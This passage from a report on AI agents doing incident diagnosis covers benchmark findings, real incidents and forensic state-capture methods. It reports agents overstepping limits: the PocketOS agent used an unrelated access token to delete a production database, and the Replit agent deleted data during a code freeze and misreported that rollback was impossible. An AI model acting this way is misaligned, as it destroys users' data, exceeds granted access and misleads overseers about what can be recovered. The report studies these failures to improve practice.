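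The researchers tested ten methods. They ran nine of them with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, Runbook, is a fixed script that uses no AI model. Seven of the 19 combinations scored above 100%. The table shows the methods in those seven, along with Keep-agent, which had the best overall score on the benchmark, and ORBIT, which never changed anything.

| Method | Degradation level with Kimi K2.5 | Degradation level with GPT-5.6 Luna |
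|---|---|---|
| RAG | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| COCA | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Codex | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Code | 103.1% | 80.7% |
| ReAct | 86.9% | 100.8% |
| Runbook (no model) | 111.0% | 111.0% |
| Keep-agent | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| ORBIT (no changes made) | 92.8% | 98.6% |

Not every score above 100% proves harm. ORBIT should have scored close to 100% because it left the system alone, but with Kimi it scored seven points better than the no-action run. OpsMem with Kimi made only five changes in three runs and scored 124.3%. Either one of those changes was very damaging or the scores vary a lot from run to run. Results like 101% or 103% therefore mean very little. RAG's 150.5% is better evidence of harm, although the same method scored below 100% with the other model.

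With Kimi, 47% of RAG's 68 actions and 46% of Keep-agent's 69 changed a service that had no active injected fault of its own. Some of these actions may have been reasonable, since the agent might have acted just after a fault ended or changed a service affected by a fault elsewhere. Keep-agent also left users slightly better off than no action did, so unnecessary changes don't always hurt users.

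An agent's own actions can still confuse the investigation by triggering new alerts. One of the benchmark's alert rules fires when a pod has been unready for two minutes. If an agent restarts a service that is slow to start, the next time it wakes it could find an alert that the restart caused. Tian and colleagues don't report how many alerts the agents caused, but they record every alert and action, so somebody could estimate the number from the existing runs.

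Even without such interference, it's often hard to tell which fault caused an alert. In the three applications, 39%, 76% and 47% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault. It's also hard to tell why an alert cleared. With sixty faults over about an hour, roughly one ends every minute whatever the agent does, so an agent that restarts a service and looks again two minutes later may see an alert clear because an unrelated fault has ended.

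The benchmark counts a repair only if the agent acted on an affected service and the system then recovered before the fault was scheduled to end. By that standard, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. An agent that watches only the alerts can't make this distinction, so it may mistake the scheduled end of a fault for its own repair.

In one of the researchers' case studies, an agent hurriedly tried several changes before the correct one. Someone had deployed a service with a bad image tag, so Kubernetes couldn't find the right copy of the program, and the correct remedy was to roll back to the previous version. Claude Code identified the affected service, but first tried two configuration changes that didn't work and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It didn't get to the rollback until two minutes before the fault's scheduled end, which was too late for the repair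 to take effect. In another application, Keep-agent rolled back a service with the same type of fault within about three minutes, and the service recovered.

Failed edits can also interfere with a later rollback. Kubernetes saves a new revision whenever a deployment's pod settings change. After such an edit, going back one revision restores the faulty version rather than the last healthy one. Tian and colleagues blame delay for Claude Code's failure and don't mention this problem, but agent designers should watch for it.

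### Early hypotheses that persist

Agents settle on explanations too early even when they can't change the system, so the habit doesn't depend on write access. Write access does make it more dangerous.

*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 recorded failures from telecom, banking and online-market systems. One agent directs the investigation, and a second writes and runs code to search the telemetry. The researchers tested this design with five models, in 1,675 runs total. The agents correctly identified the failure's component, time and reason in only 3.9 to 12.5% of runs, depending on the model.

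To find out why, the researchers first used an AI model to search the runs for failure patterns. They sorted these into 12 types of pitfall and had the model answer a yes-or-no question about each one, such as "Did the agent mistake a symptom for the root cause?" People verified the classifications. Seven pitfalls concern an agent's own reasoning and execution, three concern communication between the two agents, and two occur when the agent runs out of memory or steps. The pitfalls most relevant to premature diagnosis were common:

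| Pitfall | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreting what the data mean | 71.2% |
| Skipping a relevant component or measurement | 63.9% |
| Taking a symptom for the root cause | 39.9% |
| Relying on only one kind of telemetry | 26.9% |
| Accepting a finding without cross-checking it | 18.6% |

Warning the agent about these mistakes didn't help much. For 70 banking tasks, Kim and colleagues described the common pitfalls in their instructions to Claude Sonnet 4. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same errors. Asking it to write down hypotheses for each type of measurement broadened its search, but it still misread what it found. The researchers conclude that the problem lies in the agent design that all five models used. That may be right, but the models could also share weaknesses, and the researchers didn't test them in an unrelated design.

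*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), a University of Waterloo study, looked more closely at whether agents revise their early ideas. The study ran 48,000 diagnoses based on 300 recorded faults, using six open models. The agents received alerts and could explore a map of the system, but they could not change the system itself. A separate model, GPT-5, then labelled reasoning failures in 3,073 of the traces.

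One of the labels was *anchoring*, which means fixing on one hypothesis too soon and neglecting the alternatives. Another was failing to update a belief that later evidence contradicted. When either was present, the agent was at least 15 percentage points less likely to identify the fault correctly. Anchoring occurred even though the task required three ranked hypotheses, so asking an agent for alternatives doesn't guarantee that it will seriously consider them.

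This is only an association. A difficult fault could make an agent more likely both to anchor and to be wrong, without the anchoring causing the error. The models were also fairly weak. The best one included the correct fault location and type among its three guesses in at most 36% of cases on the easier set of faults and 9% on the harder set.

Other work suggests that anchoring varies a lot with the task and the model. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gave network agents user tickets that sometimes named the wrong device or cause. The agents rejected a ticket's claim when their own probing contradicted it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measured how often models proposed tests that fit their current guess rather than tests that might refute it. Recent models with longer reasoning showed less of this bias and did better on the task. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), agents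 diagnosing a simulated appliance chose actions likely to confirm their hypothesis in about half of turns. They did so less often when they started out more uncertain.

In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) used agents to investigate software failures in driverless mining trucks. In early experiments, a single agent tended to fixate on whatever cause the person reporting the fault had suggested. The researchers therefore split the work among several agents and showed the reporter's theory to only one of them. On 12 past incidents, the group found the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent, at about nine times the cost. Twelve incidents are too few to establish that the group works better, and hiding the theory was only one of several differences between the two systems. Hiding it could also make the diagnosis worse, since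 in one case the only agent to produce a fully correct explanation was the one that had seen the reporter's theory.

### When agents have the evidence and don't use it

Preserving diagnostic evidence may not prevent most misdiagnoses. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents ran experiments on faulty organisms before committing to a diagnosis. Of 6,596 experiments, 24.1% could separate the true fault from an alternative, only slightly more than the 19.2% for experiments chosen at random. Most sessions included several experiments, and 91% of sessions produced at least one result that separated the true fault from an alternative before the diagnosis. Even in those sessions, only 30% of the diagnoses were correct.

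*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) groups recurring failures in software diagnosis by whether the agent never gathered the decisive evidence, misread it, or overrode it with unsupported reasoning. In one incident, a storage disk was slow, but the agent focused on a service that was always noisy and never checked the storage. Wang and colleagues found that agents also sometimes fail to treat missing evidence as a clue, for example when a failed component produces no logs. Such an agent might also fail to notice that its own restart had erased evidence.

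So a saved copy of the baseline probably won't help an agent that ignores or misreads it, but it could still help an engineer who checks the agent's work later.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies isolates evidence contamination. Agents working from recorded telemetry can't contaminate it. Clark and colleagues let agents change the system but don't measure how those changes affected the evidence. The no-action run used by Tian and colleagues shows what happened to users, but not whether the fault became harder to diagnose. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, recognises that an agent's actions change the evidence available for later decisions, though nobody seems to have measured how much this matters.

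One experiment would let some agents make changes at any time and require others to submit a diagnosis first. The results would help set policy, but they wouldn't isolate the effect of contaminated evidence. The agents that had to diagnose first might do better because they investigated for longer or were less committed to a particular fix.

A cleaner test would pause each run to save the system's state just before the agent's first write, and again just after it. Two new agents would then diagnose the fault, one from each copy, without seeing the first agent's reasoning, which could anchor them. If the diagnosis from the earlier copy were more accurate across runs, the difference would show how much useful evidence had disappeared.

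Some of that evidence might have disappeared anyway, so the researchers would also need a run with the same fault and the same delay but no write. Comparing the two later copies would separate the effect of the write from that of waiting. The comparison could show a net gain or loss of evidence, because some changes reveal more than they destroy.

SREGym already has most of what this experiment needs, including live systems and faults with known causes. But if contamination reduced correct diagnoses from 70% to 60%, researchers would need about 360 independent runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Clark and colleagues ran 270 for each agent under each condition. The saved copies would also have to include short-lived state, such as open connections and the contents of memory.

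## What incident reports show

Without such an experiment, the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from written accounts of real incidents. Four incidents are documented well enough to examine what the responder believed, what they had checked, what they changed, and what nobody could establish afterwards. Two of the four involved only people and happened years before anyone gave an AI agent access to a live system.

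### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The main account of the router's failure on 1 August 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

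In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders carrying the flag arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the step that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded, so the function sent orders without stopping.

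Staff saw a huge position building up in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes the router made 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

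The SEC doesn't state what the staff believed, but uninstalling the new code suggests that they blamed it. That was a reasonable guess, since the trading program it served was starting that day. Until they removed it, the seven servers with the new code were working correctly and the one without it was not. Comparing the orders leaving each server, and then the software on each, would have pointed to the missing installation. Removing the code destroyed this evidence and caused the original symptom on the other seven servers.

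Removing the new code worked as a test in a way, because the bad orders should have stopped if that code was the cause, and instead they increased. Knight could have learned the same thing by reading, without the extra trades. It is unknown how much of the loss came from the removal.

The stored evidence survived. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", all before the market opened at 9:30. Staff didn't usually read messages of this type, and nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the opening. Investigators, who had months, later worked out the cause in detail. The contamination hindered them much less than it hindered the staff, who had only minutes to find the fault.

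### GitLab

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the code-hosting company's secondary database, a running copy of the primary, fell too far behind to catch up. The standard repair was to empty the secondary's data directory and copy everything from the primary again with a tool called pg_basebackup. An engineer emptied the directory and started the tool, but it produced no meaningful output.

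After a few tries, the engineers got an error message indicating that the primary allowed too few replication connections, so they raised the limit from 3 to 32. PostgreSQL then failed to restart, so they lowered a different limit from 8,000 to 2,000. The tool still appeared to hang. Tracing its system calls showed only that it was waiting for something.

At about 23:30, one engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files in the secondary's directory. (In GitLab's first published notes, he instead suspected that the directory's presence was the problem, even though it was empty.) He set out to delete the directory but ran the command on the primary by mistake. He stopped it a second or two later, with about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes left.

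A colleague who had been away that evening later explained that the tool normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data. Nobody had tested the theory about leftover files, although listing the directory would have done so. On the wrong machine, that listing would also have shown a full database.

The GitLab engineer deleted the data because he confused two machines, and the result would have been just as bad if his theory had been right. The hour before the deletion is more relevant to diagnosis. The team was trying to explain why the backup tool printed no output, which was normal behavior. Along the way, it had changed two settings and begun to suspect that files left by its own earlier attempts were causing the problem. It had also emptied the secondary database, removing the copy that GitLab would otherwise have switched to.

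GitLab's engineers had blamed spam for the heavy load that started the trouble. They still found out afterwards that part of the load came from a background job that was deleting an employee's account, after a troll had reported the employee for abuse. 2ndQuadrant, a PostgreSQL company, wrote in *Dataloss at GitLab* that it had recently fixed a bug that could make replication hang for up to a minute, and that GitLab might or might not have run into it. It's unclear whether the deleted files would have helped to settle that question.

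### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. Its founder described the incident within about two days, before he knew whether the data could be recovered (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the hosting company, gave its account a few days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

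The two accounts agree on the main events. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the environment PocketOS used for trying out changes. It encountered a credential mismatch (a password or key was not the one the system expected) and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database.

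The agent later explained that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and didn't know that it could delete anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, but concedes that the interface made it easy to create one with too much access.

Neither of them explains what caused the credential mismatch, and the deletion may have made the cause harder to find. For example, if the password stored in the database differed from the one in the staging settings, deleting the volume removed one of the two things to compare. But this is conjecture, and the recovered data might include the password. The published evidence shows that the PocketOS agent deleted data after an untested guess, but not whether the deletion also destroyed evidence of what caused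 the mismatch.

The deletion did mislead people about whether the data could be recovered. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane concluded that they were gone. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. But Railway also kept copies at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the old deletion route the agent had used set off further deletions in Railway's records, which made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. On 27 April, Tom's Hardware reported, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data.

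### Replit

Replit is a platform where an AI agent writes and runs applications for its users. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The app used the same database for development and live use. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that the agent had deleted production data.

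It's less clear which action emptied the database. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces several of the agent's messages. In one, the agent told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since he last logged in. In another, it wrote that it had run the command db:push *because* the database appeared empty, and that it had thought this was safe because the database tool had displayed "No changes detected".

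A push command changes a database's structure to match the application's code. Prisma, which makes a similar tool, warns that such commands delete any data that no longer fits, so the push could have destroyed the records. But if the database was already empty when the agent looked, something earlier must have emptied it, perhaps another of the agent's commands. If the tool really found no changes to make, the push probably did nothing.

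Alternatively, the records may still have been there when the agent's queries came back empty for another reason, such as a wrong connection, and the push then deleted the records. SaaStr's account, in which the agent saw empty results and then ran destructive commands, fits this explanation better. Counting the records through a separate connection before the push would have shown which explanation was correct.

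The Replit case is the closer of the two agent cases to contaminated diagnosis. The agent had a symptom it couldn't explain, and before finding the cause, it ran a command that might produce the same symptom. Replit may be able to identify the original cause from its logs, and Masad promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data. He tried the platform's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. But according to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including database changes and the context of the AI conversation. Restoring the data could therefore remove the evidence of how it disappeared, unless somebody copied the evidence first. Lemkin had posted many screenshots, though not his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

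### What an agent's confession is worth

The Replit and PocketOS agents both wrote remorseful explanations, which became the best-known part of each story. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's agent admitted to "panicking in response to empty queries". Crane presented the PocketOS agent's reply as testimony, "the agent on the record, in writing".

A language model generates such a reply from the conversation so far, including the question. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed with the accusation in the question. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that this kind of questioning also makes the model's later behavior worse. A model's earlier messages shape its later ones,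 he argues, so a model that has just described itself as incompetent is more likely to keep behaving that way. He reports no experiment to support this opinion.

As in the checkout calculation, an agent's confession is evidence only to the extent that the agent would be less likely to write it if it were false. If an agent would answer "I panicked" or "I guessed" to any angry user after any disaster, the user learns almost nothing about the cause from that answer. The agent also has little private knowledge to add, because it explains an earlier command mostly from the same trajectory that a reviewer could read.

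Parts of a confession are still useful because somebody can check them. The PocketOS agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. A reviewer with the trajectory could confirm both. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging. The trajectory could show that it never checked, but not that it made this guess, because an agent that never considered environments would leave the same record. This matters for prevention because clearer documentation might correct a wrong assumption but wouldn't help an agent that never thought to look.

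The Replit agent also made a false statement about the rollback, which is another reason to be cautious about its confession. Lemkin called the statement a lie. SaaStr also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which would explain the error without any intent to deceive.

Reasoning that an agent wrote down before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because nobody had accused it of anything yet. It may still omit the real reason for the choice. People's explanations after the event have some of the same problems. For example, GitLab's two accounts differ on whether the engineer thought the directory was empty.

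### Why these cases give no rate

People publish incident reports because something went badly wrong. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's international monitor of AI incidents, explains that the case qualified because the harm had already happened. The checkout restart would never appear in such a collection because nobody had a reason to write about it. Published cases therefore overrepresent deleted databases and probably greatly underrepresent unnoticed misdiagnoses. They also can't show how often agents fail, since nobody knows how many times agents met a credential mismatch that week and handled it sensibly.

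The records can also be unreliable. The OECD's AI-generated summary lists "significant data loss" at PocketOS, although Railway recovered the data. Most first-hand accounts come from people who have a product to defend or a complaint to make.

A disputed outage at Amazon shows how little the public may learn about an incident. In February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the interruption affected one cost-management service in one region. Neither account includes the problem Kiro was working on or what it had checked first, so the outage can't be counted as an example of contaminated diagnosis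 or as a counterexample.

### Agents as automated controllers

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects worse incidents than these. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he argues that an agent operating a service is an automated control system, because it takes actions to keep the service healthy. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, but complexity also makes its behaviour harder for people to predict. He thinks that unexpected behaviour by complex controllers contributes to the worst failures, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

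Hochstein accepts that agents will repair many incidents successfully. He worries about an incident they can't handle, in which they try several repairs that each make things worse before a person joins. That person would face a problem that was already too hard for the agents and that their changes have since altered, so the baseline would be gone before anyone qualified could examine it. He can also imagine engineers fighting agents that keep attempting repairs.

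He was responding to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the opposite view. Tane wants agents to respond first, fix what they can, and call a person only for something new, "with the evidence already assembled". An agent that did this reliably would leave the engineer better informed than most are when an alarm wakes them. They disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise its limits before it starts changing things.

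Hochstein's case is a forecast, and he doesn't estimate how often such incidents would happen or how many outages agents would shorten. His main recent example is a set of security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in ways that no human colleague would have. These incidents show that agents can surprise people, but the agents weren't repairing anything. Knight's staff also made their own outage worse in much the same way, so the pattern he fears doesn't require AI.

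Still, several agents in Tian and colleagues' benchmark left users worse off than taking no action did, which gives his worry some support. Abdelwahab makes a similar claim from Railway's experience, that agents tend to keep going after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help, though he gives no figures and his company had an interest in blaming the agent. An engineer who joins late could begin by revoking the agent's permission to make changes, but that works only if the agent has no other access. The agent at PocketOS found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

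## Record the system's state before the first change

An engineer who takes over from an agent can still study the original failure if someone recorded the system's state before the agent changed it. Investigators of computer break-ins have recorded state first for decades, and most of their rules also apply to ordinary outages.

### Short-lived evidence first

In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, Brezinski and Killalea (2002) tell investigators to collect evidence in *order of volatility*, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Their example begins with the processor's registers and cache, then moves to memory and the tables of processes and network routes, and then to temporary files, disks, remote logs and archives. They also advise investigators to collect evidence before analysing it and not to shut a machine down until collection is complete. A restart shuts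 the service down, so an agent that applied this rule to checkout would have saved the ten database rows before restarting it.

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, which Kent, Chevalier and colleagues (2006) wrote for the US standards institute, puts network connections ahead of memory because they can time out at any moment. The size of the job matters too. Listing connections takes about a second. Copying all of a large program's memory can take minutes and may pause the program, and other machines may drop their connections to it in the meantime. So it makes sense to begin with two quick views, the list of connections and the list of what each thread is doing, and to copy the full memory only once those are safe. (A thread is one of the lines of work that a program carries on at the same time. In checkout, each customer request has its own.)

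The table gives an order for a service on Kubernetes, and assumes that a restart replaces the pod.

| What to record | What a restart does to it | Hypotheses it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Threads and memory | Erases both | Deadlock, memory leak, requests all waiting for the same thing |
| Network connections | Closes them | Connection leak, slow dependency, wrong address or port |
| Processes and open files | Ends the old process; the new one starts with few open files | Runaway processor use, too many open files, a forgotten job |
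| Container state | Removes the old pod's exit codes and restart count | Out-of-memory kills, failed health checks, one bad machine |
| Logs about to rotate | Deletes the old pod's logs, unless another system has copied them | Which error came first, and when |
| Configuration and deployed version | Leaves the files, but the new process may load different settings | Bad release, setting changed by hand |
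| Disk and database | Leaves stored data, but deletes files written inside the old container | Full disk, damaged data, faulty change to the tables |

The order can change if some evidence will soon be lost. By default, Kubernetes keeps at most five log files of 10 MiB for each container. If a service writes 1 MiB of timeout errors a minute, Kubernetes deletes the earliest errors, which are often the most useful, after about 50 minutes, even if nobody restarts the service. If that deletion is close, the agent should save the log first.

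An agent should record the configuration from both the files and the running process, because the two can differ. In the Valkey problem from SREGym, the bad password existed only in the running database, so a copy of the configuration file would not have shown it.

Some forensic precautions matter less in an outage. Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to bring their own tools on read-only media in case an intruder has tampered with the system's tools, but few outages involve an intruder. Recording where each piece of data came from is still worthwhile. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) accepts that responders may skip formal custody procedures when nobody expects a prosecution, but it still treats the data they collect as evidence and asks them to preserve its integrity and origin. For an agent, that means saving each result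 with the time, the machine and the exact command, somewhere the agent cannot later edit or delete it. A copy stored on the failing system can disappear along with the original, as PocketOS's founder thought his backups had.

### Ready-made checklists

The procedure for recording a system's state should be ready before an outage. Flavio Copes' *Preserve state before changing it*, a short lesson for people who run Linux servers, includes a script that saves the time, processes, memory, disk space, connections and recent logs to a dated folder. Copes allows two minutes for this and permits a restart only afterwards. He also suggests counting the lines in each file, because an empty file means a command failed silently.

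A command can also run successfully but save the wrong data. HashiCorp asks users of Vault, its program for storing passwords and keys, to collect similar data before restarting it. Its guide gives the command `ss -tnlp` for checking open connections on Linux. But the `l` option limits the output to sockets that are waiting for new connections, so the command would have missed all ten of checkout's connections to the database. Brezinski and Killalea recommend testing the procedures in advance, which would reveal this sort of gap.

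Cohen (2023), in *Quick! Grab all the evidence*, proposes having software capture the system's state as soon as an alert fires. He was writing for PagerDuty, which sells such software, but the idea suits agents well because the capture doesn't depend on their judgement. Ordinary monitoring isn't enough, he explains, because monitoring tools often don't keep thread dumps or copies of memory, which aren't needed to raise an alarm or restore service.

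Cohen notes that containers make evidence harder to collect because engineers leave debugging tools out of them to give attackers fewer opportunities. An agent can attach a temporary container that has the tools, but Clark and colleagues would count that as a write. A strict ban on writes before diagnosis could therefore stop an agent from collecting the evidence it needs.

### What each kind of copy contains

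A *thread dump* lists every thread in a program and the function it is running or waiting in. Oracle's *Prepare Java for Troubleshooting* recommends taking several before restarting a program that has stopped responding. Comparing the dumps shows whether each thread is moving.

For checkout, thread dumps would have been nearly as useful as the database rows. If the database was slow, the dumps would show ten threads waiting for query results. If connections had leaked, requests would be queuing for a connection and no thread would be using one. If the payment provider was slow, ten threads would be waiting for it, which the database rows alone can't show. But a thread dump wouldn't show which code leaked the connections, because the requests that borrowed them would already have ended.

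A *heap dump* is a copy of the objects in a program's memory. It can show that one kind of object has multiplied, the usual sign of a memory leak. Oracle notes that a Java heap dump covers only the memory Java manages directly, whereas a *core file* contains all the memory the application is using. Taking a heap dump can also change the evidence, because Java's standard command first clears out objects the program no longer uses, unless the operator tells it not to.

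Both kinds of dump capture only a single moment. To see what led up to it, Oracle suggests a continuous *flight recording*, a low-overhead log of events inside the running program. Someone has to turn it on before the failure and save it before the restart.

A *copy-on-write disk snapshot* is quick to take because the storage system only records which blocks make up the disk at that moment, instead of copying them. When a program later changes a block, the system keeps the old version for the snapshot. An ordinary backup of a live system is less consistent because, as NIST warns, some files will probably change between the start of the backup and its end.

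A disk snapshot omits everything in memory, including recent changes that the operating system hasn't yet written to disk. A restored copy therefore resembles a disk after a power cut. Databases such as PostgreSQL can recover from this state if the snapshot captured all their files at the same instant. Since stored data normally survives a restart, a disk snapshot matters most before an agent deletes files or repairs a database.

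*Point-in-time recovery* rebuilds a database as it was at a chosen moment. An engineer restores an older full backup on a separate server, then replays the database's log of changes up to that moment. This can show whether Tuesday's release deleted customers' orders. It requires a backup and an unbroken log from before the incident. It recovers only committed data, so it can't show who was connected, which queries were slow or what was waiting for a lock, and it wouldn't have helped choose between checkout's two explanations.

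A *container checkpoint* saves a running container, including its memory. Kubernetes (2022) introduced this feature for investigating suspicious containers, using a Linux tool called CRIU. An investigator can restore the copy in an isolated environment as many times as they like, or read its contents without restoring it. The CRIU project says investigators can inspect data such as process memory, open files and sockets after application failures as well as attacks. A checkpoint also includes files that differ from the container's original image, according to the feature's design document, *KEP-2008*. Checkpoints usually fail if the container is using a GPU or other special hardware that CRIU doesn't support.

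In August 2026, Kubernetes (2026) extended checkpoints to whole pods. The feature is at an early stage and also needs support from the software that runs the containers. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026), this version leaves out attached storage volumes, shared memory and hardware devices, restores a pod only on the same machine, and doesn't coordinate checkpoints of several pods. A checkpoint of the checkout service would contain its end of the ten database connections, but not the database's record of what they were doing.

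Changing a failing pod's labels is often an easier way to keep it. Kubernetes uses labels to determine which pods belong to a deployment and which receive customers' requests. If an operator changes the right labels, Kubernetes starts a replacement, and the old pod keeps running with its memory and connections intact. This is a write action that alters the situation, since no new requests arrive and slow queries may finish, but leaked connections would still be there an hour later.

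*Record-and-replay debugging* captures a program's execution over time. The debugger rr records what the operating system returns to a program and exactly when the program switches between threads. An engineer can then replay the same instructions forwards or backwards. But somebody must start the recording before the failure. rr also runs all of a program's threads on one processor core, so it is poorly suited to a busy live service. If the program waited 30 seconds for a database to answer, the recording would show the delay but not its cause. A replay also can't show what would have happened with a different setting, because it repeats the inputs of the original run.

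### When the copies don't match

Recording the parts of a system one after another can produce a combined record of a state the system was never in. Suppose checkout's database is slow. At 14:50:00, the agent reads the pool and finds all ten connections in use. At 14:50:20, the database recovers, the queries finish and the connections return to the pool. At 14:50:30, the agent reads the database and finds ten idle connections. Together, the two readings look like a connection leak, but the ten connections were never in use in the pool and idle in the database at the same time.

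*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) illustrates this problem with two processes, p and q, that pass a single token back and forth. Channel c carries messages from p to q, and channel c′ carries them back. Suppose we record p while it holds the token, then record q and both channels while the token is travelling along c. The combined record contains two tokens. If we instead record c before p sends the token, then record p, q and c′ while the token is still in c, the combined record contains no token.

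Let n be the number of messages p had sent along c when we recorded p, and n′ the number it had sent when we recorded c. The record with two tokens has n < n′, and the record with none has n > n′. A consistent record requires n = n′. Likewise, the number of messages q had received along c when we recorded q must equal the number it had received when we recorded c.

Processes without a shared clock can't simply agree to record themselves at the same instant. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm uses a special message, called a marker, to separate what happened before the recording from what happened after:

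1. A process starts by recording its own state. Before it sends anything else, it sends a marker along every outgoing channel.
2. When a marker reaches a process that has not yet recorded its state, the process records it immediately, records that channel as empty, and sends its own markers.
3. When a marker reaches a process that has already recorded its state, the process records the channel as containing whatever messages arrived on it in between.

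Suppose the token is travelling from p to q along c when q starts a recording. q records that it has no token and sends a marker along c′. The token then reaches q. Since q has already recorded its state but has not received a marker along c, it records the token as in transit on c. When q's marker reaches p, p records that it has no token, records c′ as empty and sends a marker along c. When that marker arrives, q finishes its record of c, with the token in it. The complete record correctly shows one token, in transit.

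The recorded state may still be one that the system was never in at any single instant. Chandy and Lamport guarantee that the system could have reached it from the state in which the recording began, and could have gone from it to the state in which the recording ended. This is enough to detect a condition that never goes away by itself, such as a deadlock. If the record shows a deadlock, the system is still deadlocked when the recording ends. The same is true of a leaked connection, which stays leaked until somebody restarts the service. But a slow database can recover during the recording, so the record can't establish that it is still slow.

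The algorithm also assumes that channels deliver messages in order and without errors, and that every process handles markers. Checkout and PostgreSQL don't exchange markers, so the agent needs a simpler check. It can read the pool, then the database, then the pool again within a few seconds. If both pool readings show all ten connections in use, and the database shows that each had been idle since before the first reading, the gap between readings doesn't affect the result. Comparing times from two machines requires knowing how far apart their clocks are, which is why Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to record clock drift.

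### Freezing a whole incident

Wang and colleagues' Cloud-OpsBench shows how much of an incident a small record can hold. After an injected fault passed their checks, they ran twelve diagnostic tools on the live system, using every valid combination of arguments they could derive from its services, machines and source files, and stored the responses. An agent that later requests a service's logs gets the stored response, and equivalent requests return the same one.

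| Application | Services | Stored responses per case | Size per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineBoutique | 11 | 599 | 3.46 MiB |
| TrainTicket | 41 | 1,708 | 8.75 MiB |

These figures are averages. Each response takes up only five or six kibibytes, whereas a memory dump of a single service can be a thousand times larger than the whole record.

The record is small partly because its logs, events and measurements cover only the period between the last health check before the fault and the confirmation of the fault's symptoms. An agent can't look up the system's state a week earlier or what happened afterward. None of the twelve tools lists a program's threads or a database's sessions. Measurements are available only as alerts, which fire when a value crosses a threshold. One of the benchmark's faults exhausts a database's connections, much like the checkout incident, but the agent has to diagnose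 it from logs, settings and source code.

If an agent queries a saved incident for data that was not recorded, it gets an error or an empty result. The agent could easily take an empty result to mean that nothing was wrong, so the saved incident should list the checks that nobody ran.

Wang and colleagues also knew the fault, so they could keep only the cases in which the stored responses contained everything needed to diagnose it. In a real outage, nobody can be sure that the capture includes the decisive fact. NIST advises collecting as much short-lived data as possible when in doubt, but running hundreds of queries against a failing system has drawbacks too.

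### What a capture costs

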